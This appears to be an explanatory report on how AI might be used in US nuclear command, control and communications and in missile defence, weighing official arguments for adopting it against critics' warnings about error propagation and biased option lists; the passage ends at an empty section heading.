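# AI in nuclear command, control and communications and in missile defence: uses short of weapons release, and their risks

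## How nuclear command and missile defence work, and where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, networks, command posts and procedures through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Missile defence uses many of the same sensors to find incoming missiles and guide interceptors towards them. Computers have run parts of both since the 1950s. Governments can now add software that learns from data, and software that reads, writes and carries out tasks on its own. The United States says that a human will always make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but specialists disagree sharply about how much AI should do in warning, intelligence, planning, communications and defence.

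More is publicly known about the American system than about any other. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as about as vast and old as the American one, and China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware. It describes India's and Pakistan's as more centralised, with command hubs closer to the seats of government.

### Deterrence and the command system

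*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes nuclear deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable harm in return. For that threat to be believable, a president needs not only the weapons but also a way to learn of an attack and get an order to the crews. NC3 provides this, so officials often call it the "fourth leg" of the nuclear forces, alongside land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

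A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are the safest part of this capability because they are hard to find. Missiles in silos sit at known locations, so an attack could destroy them unless the state launches them first. This vulnerability causes most of the time pressure in the American system. The command links also have to survive, because an attacker who killed the leadership or cut its communications might prevent retaliation without attacking a submarine. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that the United States keeps aircraft with long trailing antennas for this reason, so that they can relay orders to submerged submarines.

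Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build more weapons for fear of a first strike. It depends on what each side believes about the other. If one state gets better at finding its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or at shooting down the few missiles that would survive an attack, the rival may fear losing its deterrent and build more weapons or plan to fire sooner. Both states may end up less safe even if neither meant to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* raises this concern about AI that could track other countries' nuclear forces.

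### Five functions and the always/never rule

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) names five essential functions of nuclear command and control. In plainer words than the Pentagon's, they are:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation: noticing a launch, then working out what it is, where it is going and how large the attack is;
- adaptive nuclear planning: preparing strike options and revising them as events change;
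- decision-making conferencing: connecting the president with commanders and advisers;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces, which includes knowing which forces are ready and moving them.

Cortino and Murphy still use an older list from the Pentagon's 2020 handbook, which divides much the same work into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. They count more than 250 components behind these functions, from satellites to telephone lines, and describe the whole as a patchwork that grew over decades.

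All of nuclear command and control follows the rule that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Hays calls these two requirements positive and negative control. Measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. Spare radios and backup command posts support positive control, while electronic locks on the weapons, the requirement that two people act together, and the splitting of secret codes between people support negative control. But a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who lacks the code, and an extra route for orders can also carry a false order. Hays notes that the designers of the electronic locks meant them to slow things down. Anyone proposing AI for its speed has to explain which kind of control the speed supports and how it affects the other.

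### A missile warning, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out how a warning would unfold if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, and the table condenses its timeline. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command. NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and STRATCOM is the US command in charge of nuclear forces.

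| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If it is medium or high, staff notify the president and bring advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
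| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice, and the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity by code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
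| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

Satellites detect a missile first, from the intense heat of its engines, which burn for only four to seven minutes. Radars detect it later, once it has climbed above their horizon. American practice requires detection by both before officers treat a warning as confirmed, a rule called dual phenomenology. The two sensors work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false detection in one, such as sunlight glinting off cloud, is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same place and time. According to Hays, the Pentagon issued guidance on dual phenomenology after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

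On Blair's schedule, though, one kind of sensor is enough to start the conference, and the radar evidence arrives when the president is already on the line and weighing what to do.

Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute (a different person from Hays) obtained the STRATCOM instruction that governed this work in 2011, though newer rules may have replaced parts of it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026) reports that the instruction divides warning into three stages: picking an event out of the background noise, judging whether it threatens American interests, and passing the result to command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". It also sets two standards. Commanders in a region such as Europe or the Middle East face short-range missiles, so they want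 the quickest possible notice and tolerate more false reports, while warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. Software that suits regional warning may therefore be wrong for warning of an attack on North America.

The conference involves limited deliberation. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, and that they speak only if the president asks for their views. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. The president alone decides, and the order is about half the length of a tweet.

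Estimates of the time left to the president differ. Blair's schedule gives at most seven minutes, including time spent listening to briefers. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the time for weighing the options at two to three minutes "at best". The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows two minutes to launch land-based missiles and twelve to launch from submarines. Subtracting these from a thirty-minute flight leaves an upper limit of 28 and 18 minutes respectively, which must also cover detection and assessment.

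These deadlines apply only if the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. Submarines can fire later, and in Blair's timeline they start 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have landed. The National Security Archive (2019) documented how the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into American war plans. The US government has never said publicly whether it would fire early or ride out the attack, and Hays describes the ambiguity as deliberate.

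Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, but "only minutes" for missiles from submarines, hypersonic weapons and missiles fired within a region. In Blair's timeline, a submarine's missile that took less than seventeen minutes would land before the president had chosen a response. The Institute for Defense Analyses judged an attack aimed at the national leadership to be the most worrying case for decision time. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles launched off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, in which case faster processing would not help.

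### Missile defence shares the sensors

A missile-defence system has to detect a missile, track it, tell the real warhead from decoys and debris (called discrimination), and steer an interceptor into its path. Much of the equipment is used for both attack warning and missile defence. Hayes lists upgraded radars in Greenland, California and England whose operators supply both attack warning and tracking data for interceptors. Saltini and colleagues describe a transportable radar, the AN/TPY-2, with one mode for detecting missiles as they rise and another for guiding interceptors towards a descending warhead. Much of Golden Dome, the far larger missile-defence system that the United States is planning, would presumably also serve both purposes.

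A state could fully automate the firing of interceptors without changing how it orders the use of nuclear weapons. But missile defence and nuclear command share sensors. New software that improves interception on a shared radar also changes one of the two sources that must agree before a president hears that an attack is confirmed.

### Seventy years of automation, and three kinds of software

In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, an air-defence network whose computers processed radar data on Soviet bombers and guided fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System followed in 1961. Its radars picked up more clutter than human operators could have sorted unaided, and Hays describes how automatic signal processing filtered it. The system gave leaders about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive. From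 about 1970, satellites of the Defense Support Program automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust.

All of these ran on rules that people wrote by hand. For example, an engineer might specify that a heat source counts as a possible launch if it exceeds a certain brightness and rises for a certain number of seconds. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can trace why. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) class such systems as AI and say that early-warning networks rely on them, with human operators validating the result. They add that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they could inspect and predict.

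In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The examples might be recordings of missile exhaust and of ordinary background, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it can tell them apart. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers. The resulting program can detect patterns that no engineer could have described, but it is harder to inspect than a hand-written rule. Its makers also know much less about how it will behave on inputs unlike its examples, and there are no real examples of a large nuclear attack.

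Large language models learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions or draft a plan. An agent is a system, now often a language model with access to other software, that works towards a goal in steps it chooses itself. These tools could be used in almost all of the five functions, because much staff work is reading and writing. They can also produce false statements that sound certain, which the Federation of American Scientists memo singles out as especially dangerous here.

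Using the term "AI" for both hand-written rules and language models causes a good deal of confusion. Nuclear command has used hand-written rules for decades, but that history is weak evidence about how a language model would perform in the same role.

### What is publicly known to be in use

Secrecy limits what outsiders can establish. The best-established public example of newer software is Pathfinder, which NORAD uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously worked from separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder helped operators assess threats faster. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

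Saltini and colleagues list four kinds of automation already used in American decision support. Algorithms characterise a possible attack from sensor data, reporting systems automatically track the readiness of nuclear forces, and software in command centres presents options and their consequences. The fourth kind composes the coded launch message once a human has decided to launch. These functions do not necessarily involve machine learning, and Saltini and colleagues do not say that they do.

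They go further and judge it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, but the evidence for that is thinner. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning or command systems. Statements by STRATCOM are more direct. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton was declaring an intention, and Hays could find no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

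AI may also enter nuclear command without a decision to put it there. Most NC3 components also serve conventional forces, so an upgrade bought for conventional war could change what nuclear commanders see. For example, the Pentagon is building CJADC2, a network that will use AI to connect sensors and weapons across the conventional services. Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to nuclear command.

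### The line between support use and weapons release

Weapons release covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and the transmission and execution of that order. Support use is any use of AI in NC3, intelligence or missile defence that plays no part in weapons release. American officials draw a similar boundary. In its defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. General Cotton's broader pledge was to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Taken literally, that covers warning and advice as well as the order.

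The best-known system that takes part in weapons release is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security journal, describes it as monitoring for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and then, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passing launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) likewise calls it "semiautomated". Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes the missiles as launching without such an official. The difference is large, but in both accounts a machine determines whether the power to fire has left the leaders' hands, which is part of weapons release. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on combat duty, and a former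 commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

Two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, have proposed something comparable. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are reducing the time American leaders would have to detect an attack, decide and respond, and that without enough time the threat of retaliation would fail. It suggested an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs" strategic forces. One reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster" and said it rested on too optimistic a view of what automated systems will be able to do. Lowther later said that the title was meant to provoke, but the pair renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Many people who reject the proposal share their concern about shrinking decision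 time, and that concern drives much of the interest in AI for support.

Two uses are hard to classify. The first is software that drafts strike options. Today a president picks from a library of prepared plans, which STRATCOM's planners can adapt to the crisis. Saltini and colleagues foresee AI tools that would keep generating and re-ranking options as intelligence comes in. By the definition this is support use, since a draft has no effect until the president selects it. But it is about as close to the decision as support can get, because a president with only a few minutes will choose from the options presented. Blair's timeline allows one minute for presenting the options, their consequences and a recommendation. The software is doing staff work if officers examined each option beforehand and could have rejected it, but if it produced the option during those few minutes, the president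 may be approving a plan that no human has checked. Hays puts such strike packages, when acted on without senior human review, in the highest category of risk.

The second is software that routes an order a human has already given and authenticated. It makes no decision about war, but it falls outside support use because transmission is part of weapons release. The strictness is also practical, because losing the message would violate the "always" half of the rule, and sending the wrong message, or the right one to the wrong crews, would violate the "never" half. People have made this kind of mistake too, and Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

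Weapons release has involved automation for some time, as the message-composing systems show, so the definition cannot be a ban on computers there. It marks where a learning system would need a separate justification from the one that covers maintenance records or sensor data. The same network may carry a routine readiness report one minute and a launch order the next. AI that manages the network's traffic is in support use when it handles the report but takes part in weapons release when it handles the order, unless engineers give launch orders a separate path.

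## The case for using AI: abstaining would weaken deterrence

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has made the main official case for AI in nuclear command. Its commanders accept that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They want AI for much of the work around that decision, and they think a country that went without it would deter its enemies less well. Pieced together from their speeches and testimony, the argument runs as follows:

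- An opponent holds back because it believes that American warning, decision-making and retaliation would all work.
- Ageing equipment, growing volumes of data, faster missiles and threats to satellites are eroding that belief.
- AI can repair some of the loss without taking any part in weapons release.
- Rivals will use AI whatever the United States does.
- So if the United States abstains, it will have a weaker deterrent.

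### What STRATCOM wants, and what it promises

General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, gave the fullest version of this case to military intelligence and technology staff. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" so that leaders could respond in complex situations with little time. He wanted machines to take over manual data entry and to analyse and display information when time was short. In the same passage, he said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us."

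A month later, Cotton gave a more concrete example, quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). If a president asked for something new, Cotton would have to say "I'll get back to you in a couple of hours". With AI, the command might return with options in a couple of minutes. Cotton also wanted to process surveillance data and see the state of American forces more quickly. But he said STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

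Saving hours would help most in a slow crisis, such as a regional war in which the president wants an option that nobody has prepared. It would help much less after a warning of a large missile attack, when the president may have only minutes to choose from existing plans.

At a panel in March 2025 that Trevithick covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that without AI "we're going to lose". Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot cybersecurity trends. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, wants AI to flag signs of change before a human analyst would see them, and wants wargaming software that can model missions quickly.

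All of them promise human control. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the same 2025 panel that a human would always decide whether to use the weapon, and "that human will be the president". *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) quotes Cotton's Senate testimony that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". GovCIO Media reported in August 2026 that Correll wants AI to make deterrence stronger and miscalculation less likely while leaving judgement to people. These promises are firm about who decides but much less specific about how a person would check what the software had selected, summarised or left out.

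### Does deterrence depend on the command system?

In his speech, Cotton links deterrence directly to NC3. He says adversaries "must know" that it is ready at all hours and that nobody can compromise or defeat it, and that this knowledge "persuades them to avoid taking action against us".

One objection is that survivable weapons deter even if their command is slow. An opponent planning a first strike has to account for submarines that it can't find. The submarines' missiles would be just as destructive if they arrived a day later, so saving a few minutes in a command centre should add little to deterrence.

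Defenders of the argument can reply that submarines need orders, and an opponent might gamble that none would reach them. A slow command system could also lose the silo-based missiles. This reply works but narrows the claim, because deterrence depends heavily on a command system that survives an attack, and on a fast one mainly if the United States wants to be able to launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit. Yet much of what officials say about AI concerns speed.

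Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. By that standard, the United States has little reason to hurry. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll told a STRATCOM symposium in August 2026 that he was "absolutely confident" in the current and future deterrent. But Correll also said that decisions made now would have to serve for 50 to 70 years, and the modernisation he described includes AI. His confidence shows that STRATCOM sees no emergency today, but not that the command thinks it could do without AI for decades.

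### What is wearing the system down

There is good evidence that US nuclear systems are ageing. General Stephen Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate that the president's NC3 systems have a Cold War-era architecture and that "there is no remaining margin in our legacy forces" (Davis 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). At least in the missiles, ageing has not yet led to failure. Davis lists 410 risks from ageing parts in the Minuteman III, but also says that 98% of the missiles are ready for their mission.

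On data, Cotton spoke of terabytes that would "hit the floor" without AI, meaning that nobody would ever look at them.

The missile and satellite problems make each other worse, because the United States is coming to depend more on satellites to track missiles as satellites become easier to attack. Davis points to China's DF-5C, unveiled in September 2025, which may be able to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit and so attack from an unexpected direction. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, testified in 2025 that American tracking systems suit traditional ballistic missiles better than newer types, which the military will be able to follow only from space (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). An article published by Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, quotes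 Whiting calling a possible Russian nuclear weapon in orbit "the single greatest threat to our space architecture".

A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why AI is the answer. Old radios need replacing, and vulnerable satellites need protection or spares, because software can't recover data from a destroyed satellite. Cotton also complained in his speech of incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to run new systems. The command would have to fix both before AI could do much good.

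Supporters of using AI reply that new hardware takes many years to arrive and produces still more data when it does. In the meantime, software might combine weak signals from whichever sensors still work. This seems right, and it makes AI a useful addition to modernisation, but it doesn't make AI a substitute for the new equipment or show that a modernised system without AI would fail to deter.

The argument also depends on what opponents believe. The officials describe old equipment and new threats, but they don't present evidence that leaders in Moscow or Beijing have begun to doubt that the United States could retaliate.

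### Can AI help without touching weapons release?

Many of the proposed uses clearly can. A program that predicts when a generator will fail has no part in ordering a nuclear strike.

However, one of the most valuable proposals would involve AI in weapons release, because it would help transmit the order to fire. Neuman wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message "from the decision maker to the shooter" when an enemy may have compromised some of the routes. If an attack had destroyed half the network, this could determine whether a retaliatory order arrived at all, so it supports second-strike capability more directly than a faster briefing would. Advocates can leave this proposal out and keep a more modest list, or they can defend it separately, but they can't count its benefits while also saying that AI will stay out of weapons release.

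Critics also object that support software can influence a decision without making it. Cotton acknowledged the danger and called for research into "emergent and unexpected behaviors" and into the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making. Rose thought robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks. Horowitz is optimistic because militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Difficulty in validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

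Horowitz cautions that no empirical evidence yet settles whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, and that there are good arguments on both sides. He expects the answer to change over time. Early on, people trust a new technology more than its performance deserves and stop looking for its mistakes. Later the technology improves, but people may distrust it and lose the benefit. The case against abstaining is therefore better as a warning against rejecting AI once it has improved than as a reason to adopt it quickly before then.

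Supporters of using AI disagree about speed. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants planners to use AI forecasts of an adversary's reactions and thinks it would be irresponsible to refuse them if they beat human judgement. But he also accepts that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good, whereas STRATCOM talks much more freely about acceleration.

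### What follows if rivals use AI

Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly will have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". Cotton said in 2024 that the United States was ahead of its adversaries and had to extend its lead. China and Russia both have military AI programmes, though outsiders know little about whether or how they use AI in nuclear command.

Correll's claim covers sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command across the whole military. It may be true of conventional war but have little bearing on nuclear deterrence. If China used AI to schedule missile maintenance, for example, the American ability to retaliate would not change.

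Some rival uses would matter much more. Correll warned that adversaries could use advanced AI for better cyberattacks, for large volumes of believable disinformation, and for targeting that would leave leaders less time to decide and make escalation more likely. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) also quotes him saying that adversaries will try to "delay or distort our decision-making". Defenders may well need AI against faster and more numerous cyberattacks, because human staff can't inspect network traffic at that pace. This is probably the best part of the competitive argument. But if a rival used AI to hunt submarines, the United States might do better with quieter submarines than with AI in its command centres. Anyone making the competitive argument has to match each rival use with an American use that would counter it.

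### Would an opponent know, or believe it?

Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, and NC3 software is secret. A rival can watch the United States build a submarine or test a missile, but it can't see whether a warning program has improved. If the rival never learns of the improvement, the improvement can't affect its decision to attack. The software might still help the United States in a war, but that benefit is separate from deterrence.

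Cotton's speech gives one answer, that technological superiority "creates uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries" and so strengthens deterrence. This seems to conflict with his statement that adversaries must *know* the system works. Perhaps he means that they should be sure of retaliation but unsure how to prevent it. Governments can also use exercises, budgets and public testimony to show results without revealing code. But a rival that hears STRATCOM relies on AI might wrongly conclude that the system has a new weakness for hackers to exploit, or that the United States is preparing to strike first.

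One set of experiments tests whether involving a machine makes a nuclear threat more believable, but the machine in them launches the weapons. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's attack. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support the attack.

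The researchers ran the experiment three times:

| Participants | Design | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to cross the red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | As before, but without the statement that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not statistically significant |
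| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each person read both versions, in random order | About 39% for both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The members of Parliament were less willing to test an automated Russia, even though they did not think it was more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation has been tested. Respondents in the first public sample also rated the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher under automation, while the members of Parliament's estimates did not differ significantly.

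The study gives some support to the idea behind a "dead hand", that a leader can make a threat more frightening by giving up the power to withdraw it. But the study applies imperfectly even to a dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the Soviet system was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike, whereas the Russia imagined in the study uses its machine to protect a conquest.

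The results don't apply to support uses. The theory behind the experiment is that a threat is more credible when a computer will carry it out whatever the consequences and no human can back down. Support AI leaves the decision to a human, and STRATCOM promises to keep it that way. No participant read about a leader who makes the decision with AI's help. STRATCOM is also making a claim about ability, that better software would convince an opponent that the warning would arrive and the order would get through. The experiment held Russia's military capabilities constant and varied who controlled the launch, so it could not have detected that effect.

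The participants also had information that real opponents would lack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. The researchers did this to compare two strong threats, and they acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't resolve the problem of secret software.

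### Four versions of the argument

People who say that abstaining is dangerous may have quite different dangers in mind, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

In the *vulnerability* version of the argument, a blinded or slow command invites attack. This holds only if an opponent thinks it could stop retaliation by striking the command system, and if AI makes that look less likely. The argument is harder to make for the United States, which has submarines at sea. It fits better for a state with few missiles, no reliable submarines and a nearby enemy. But Horowitz's theory implies that such a state is also the most likely to adopt AI recklessly, because it fears losing everything in a first strike.

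In the *competition* version, American command may be sound today, and the danger is that a rival gains an edge. This argument holds only if the edge matters at the nuclear level and American AI can cancel it. An AI-aided cyberattack that could silence command posts would matter at that level, but an advantage in logistics would not. Both sides can reason this way, and each may then field software before it has finished testing, for fear that the other is about to do the same.

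The *reassurance* version of the argument concerns allies. The United States promises to defend NATO members, Japan and South Korea, partly so that they don't need nuclear weapons of their own. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, thought that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. Cotton said that AI would help the United States coordinate with allies and that shared technology would strengthen their collective deterrent. But this would reassure only allies who doubt America's ability to respond, because software can't relieve doubts about its political commitment. Senator Jack Reed's concern at the 2025 Senate hearing was about commitment: he worried about how allies would react if an American no longer held NATO's top military post, through which the release codes for nuclear weapons on NATO aircraft pass.

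The *safety* version of the argument is that a state that abstains may continue to have false alarms and make hurried decisions that it could have avoided. This version doesn't depend on deterrence being weak, and it also appeals to people outside the military. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, grants that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes, and that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think.

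The safety version of this argument holds only if AI reduces errors in the rare cases that matter, its users keep checking it, and the time it saves gives the president longer to decide. If software confirms a launch two minutes sooner but commanders then ask for a decision two minutes sooner, the president has no more time to think than before.

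## The case for keeping AI out of warning and nuclear decision-making

Officials who want AI in nuclear command promise that a human will always decide. Their critics agree with this promise but think it is not enough. A president learns of an attack only through reports from staff and machines, so whoever shapes those reports also shapes the decision, even if machines are banned from launching weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm.

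These critics include Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warned that AI could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. Another critic, Daryl Kimball, directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that works for limits on nuclear weapons. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he called the rule of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient".

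Kimball was speaking at a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders that the Vatican hosted in July 2026. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, participants repeatedly asked what human control means once AI affects the integrity of the information people rely on.

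### How an error could reach the president

Shanahan worries most about systems outside nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed or could feed into them. Shanahan's examples include tools with no obvious connection to nuclear weapons, such as the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that help staff analyse a mission.

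An invented example shows how a mistake in such a tool could travel during a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent:

1. An image classifier examines satellite pictures of a road and labels six lorries as mobile missile launchers, with 70% confidence. The army bought it to count vehicles, and for that purpose it is accurate enough.
2. The database records a detection but drops the 70%, because it treats anything above a set threshold as a launcher.
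3. The detection prompts a second program to search for radio traffic near the road. It finds more than usual and flags it.
4. A language model that drafts summaries combines the two reports and writes that imagery and signals both indicate launchers leaving their base.
5. An analyst with dozens of summaries to check corrects the wording and signs it. Readers now see a human assessment.
6. Staff preparing a nuclear briefing reduce the summary to one line, which tells the president that the opponent is dispersing its nuclear missiles.

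If the president asked how sure the staff were, they could truthfully say that two kinds of intelligence agreed. But any convoy of lorries would have produced the radio traffic, so the traffic didn't confirm anything about launchers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the launchers had left was 2% before any report, and that a report of this kind is ten times as likely if they have left as if they haven't. One report raises the chance to about 17%, and two independent reports would raise it to about 67%. The briefing therefore implies a 67% chance when the president should believe it is 17%.

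Human analysts also count the same evidence twice, but software can repeat the error across many reports within minutes. Teams that use the same model may make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they receive, and that a real crisis may leave no time to ask. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

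Something similar to the early steps happened in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that one unnamed source said "almost started a war". According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints more of the story. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had prepared it with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

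The case had nothing to do with nuclear command, and people did catch the error. But the analyst's superiors apparently learned that a chatbot was involved only at the last moment, and they had time to look into it because ships move slowly. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the mistake, but Shanahan's disclosure rule might have led someone to check the cargo sooner.

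### Accurate information can mislead too

Better software might remove errors like these, but Slovic and Lin argue that accuracy wouldn't be enough, because people respond badly even to correct information about nuclear war. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

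Slovic and Lin's evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). The researchers described a winnable ground war with Iran and offered the alternative of a nuclear strike on a city, which would end the war sooner with no more American troops killed. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

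The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

No AI took part in this experiment, and the participants were not presidents or generals, but it suggests that the choice of options on a list can change a decision even when every figure on the list is correct. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-made lists that leave out more creative solutions. But human planners can also write a bad list, and software could help by always including a non-nuclear option. The experiment therefore supports taking great care over who or what writes the list, but only indirectly supports keeping AI out of that task.

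### Why an added safeguard can cause an accident

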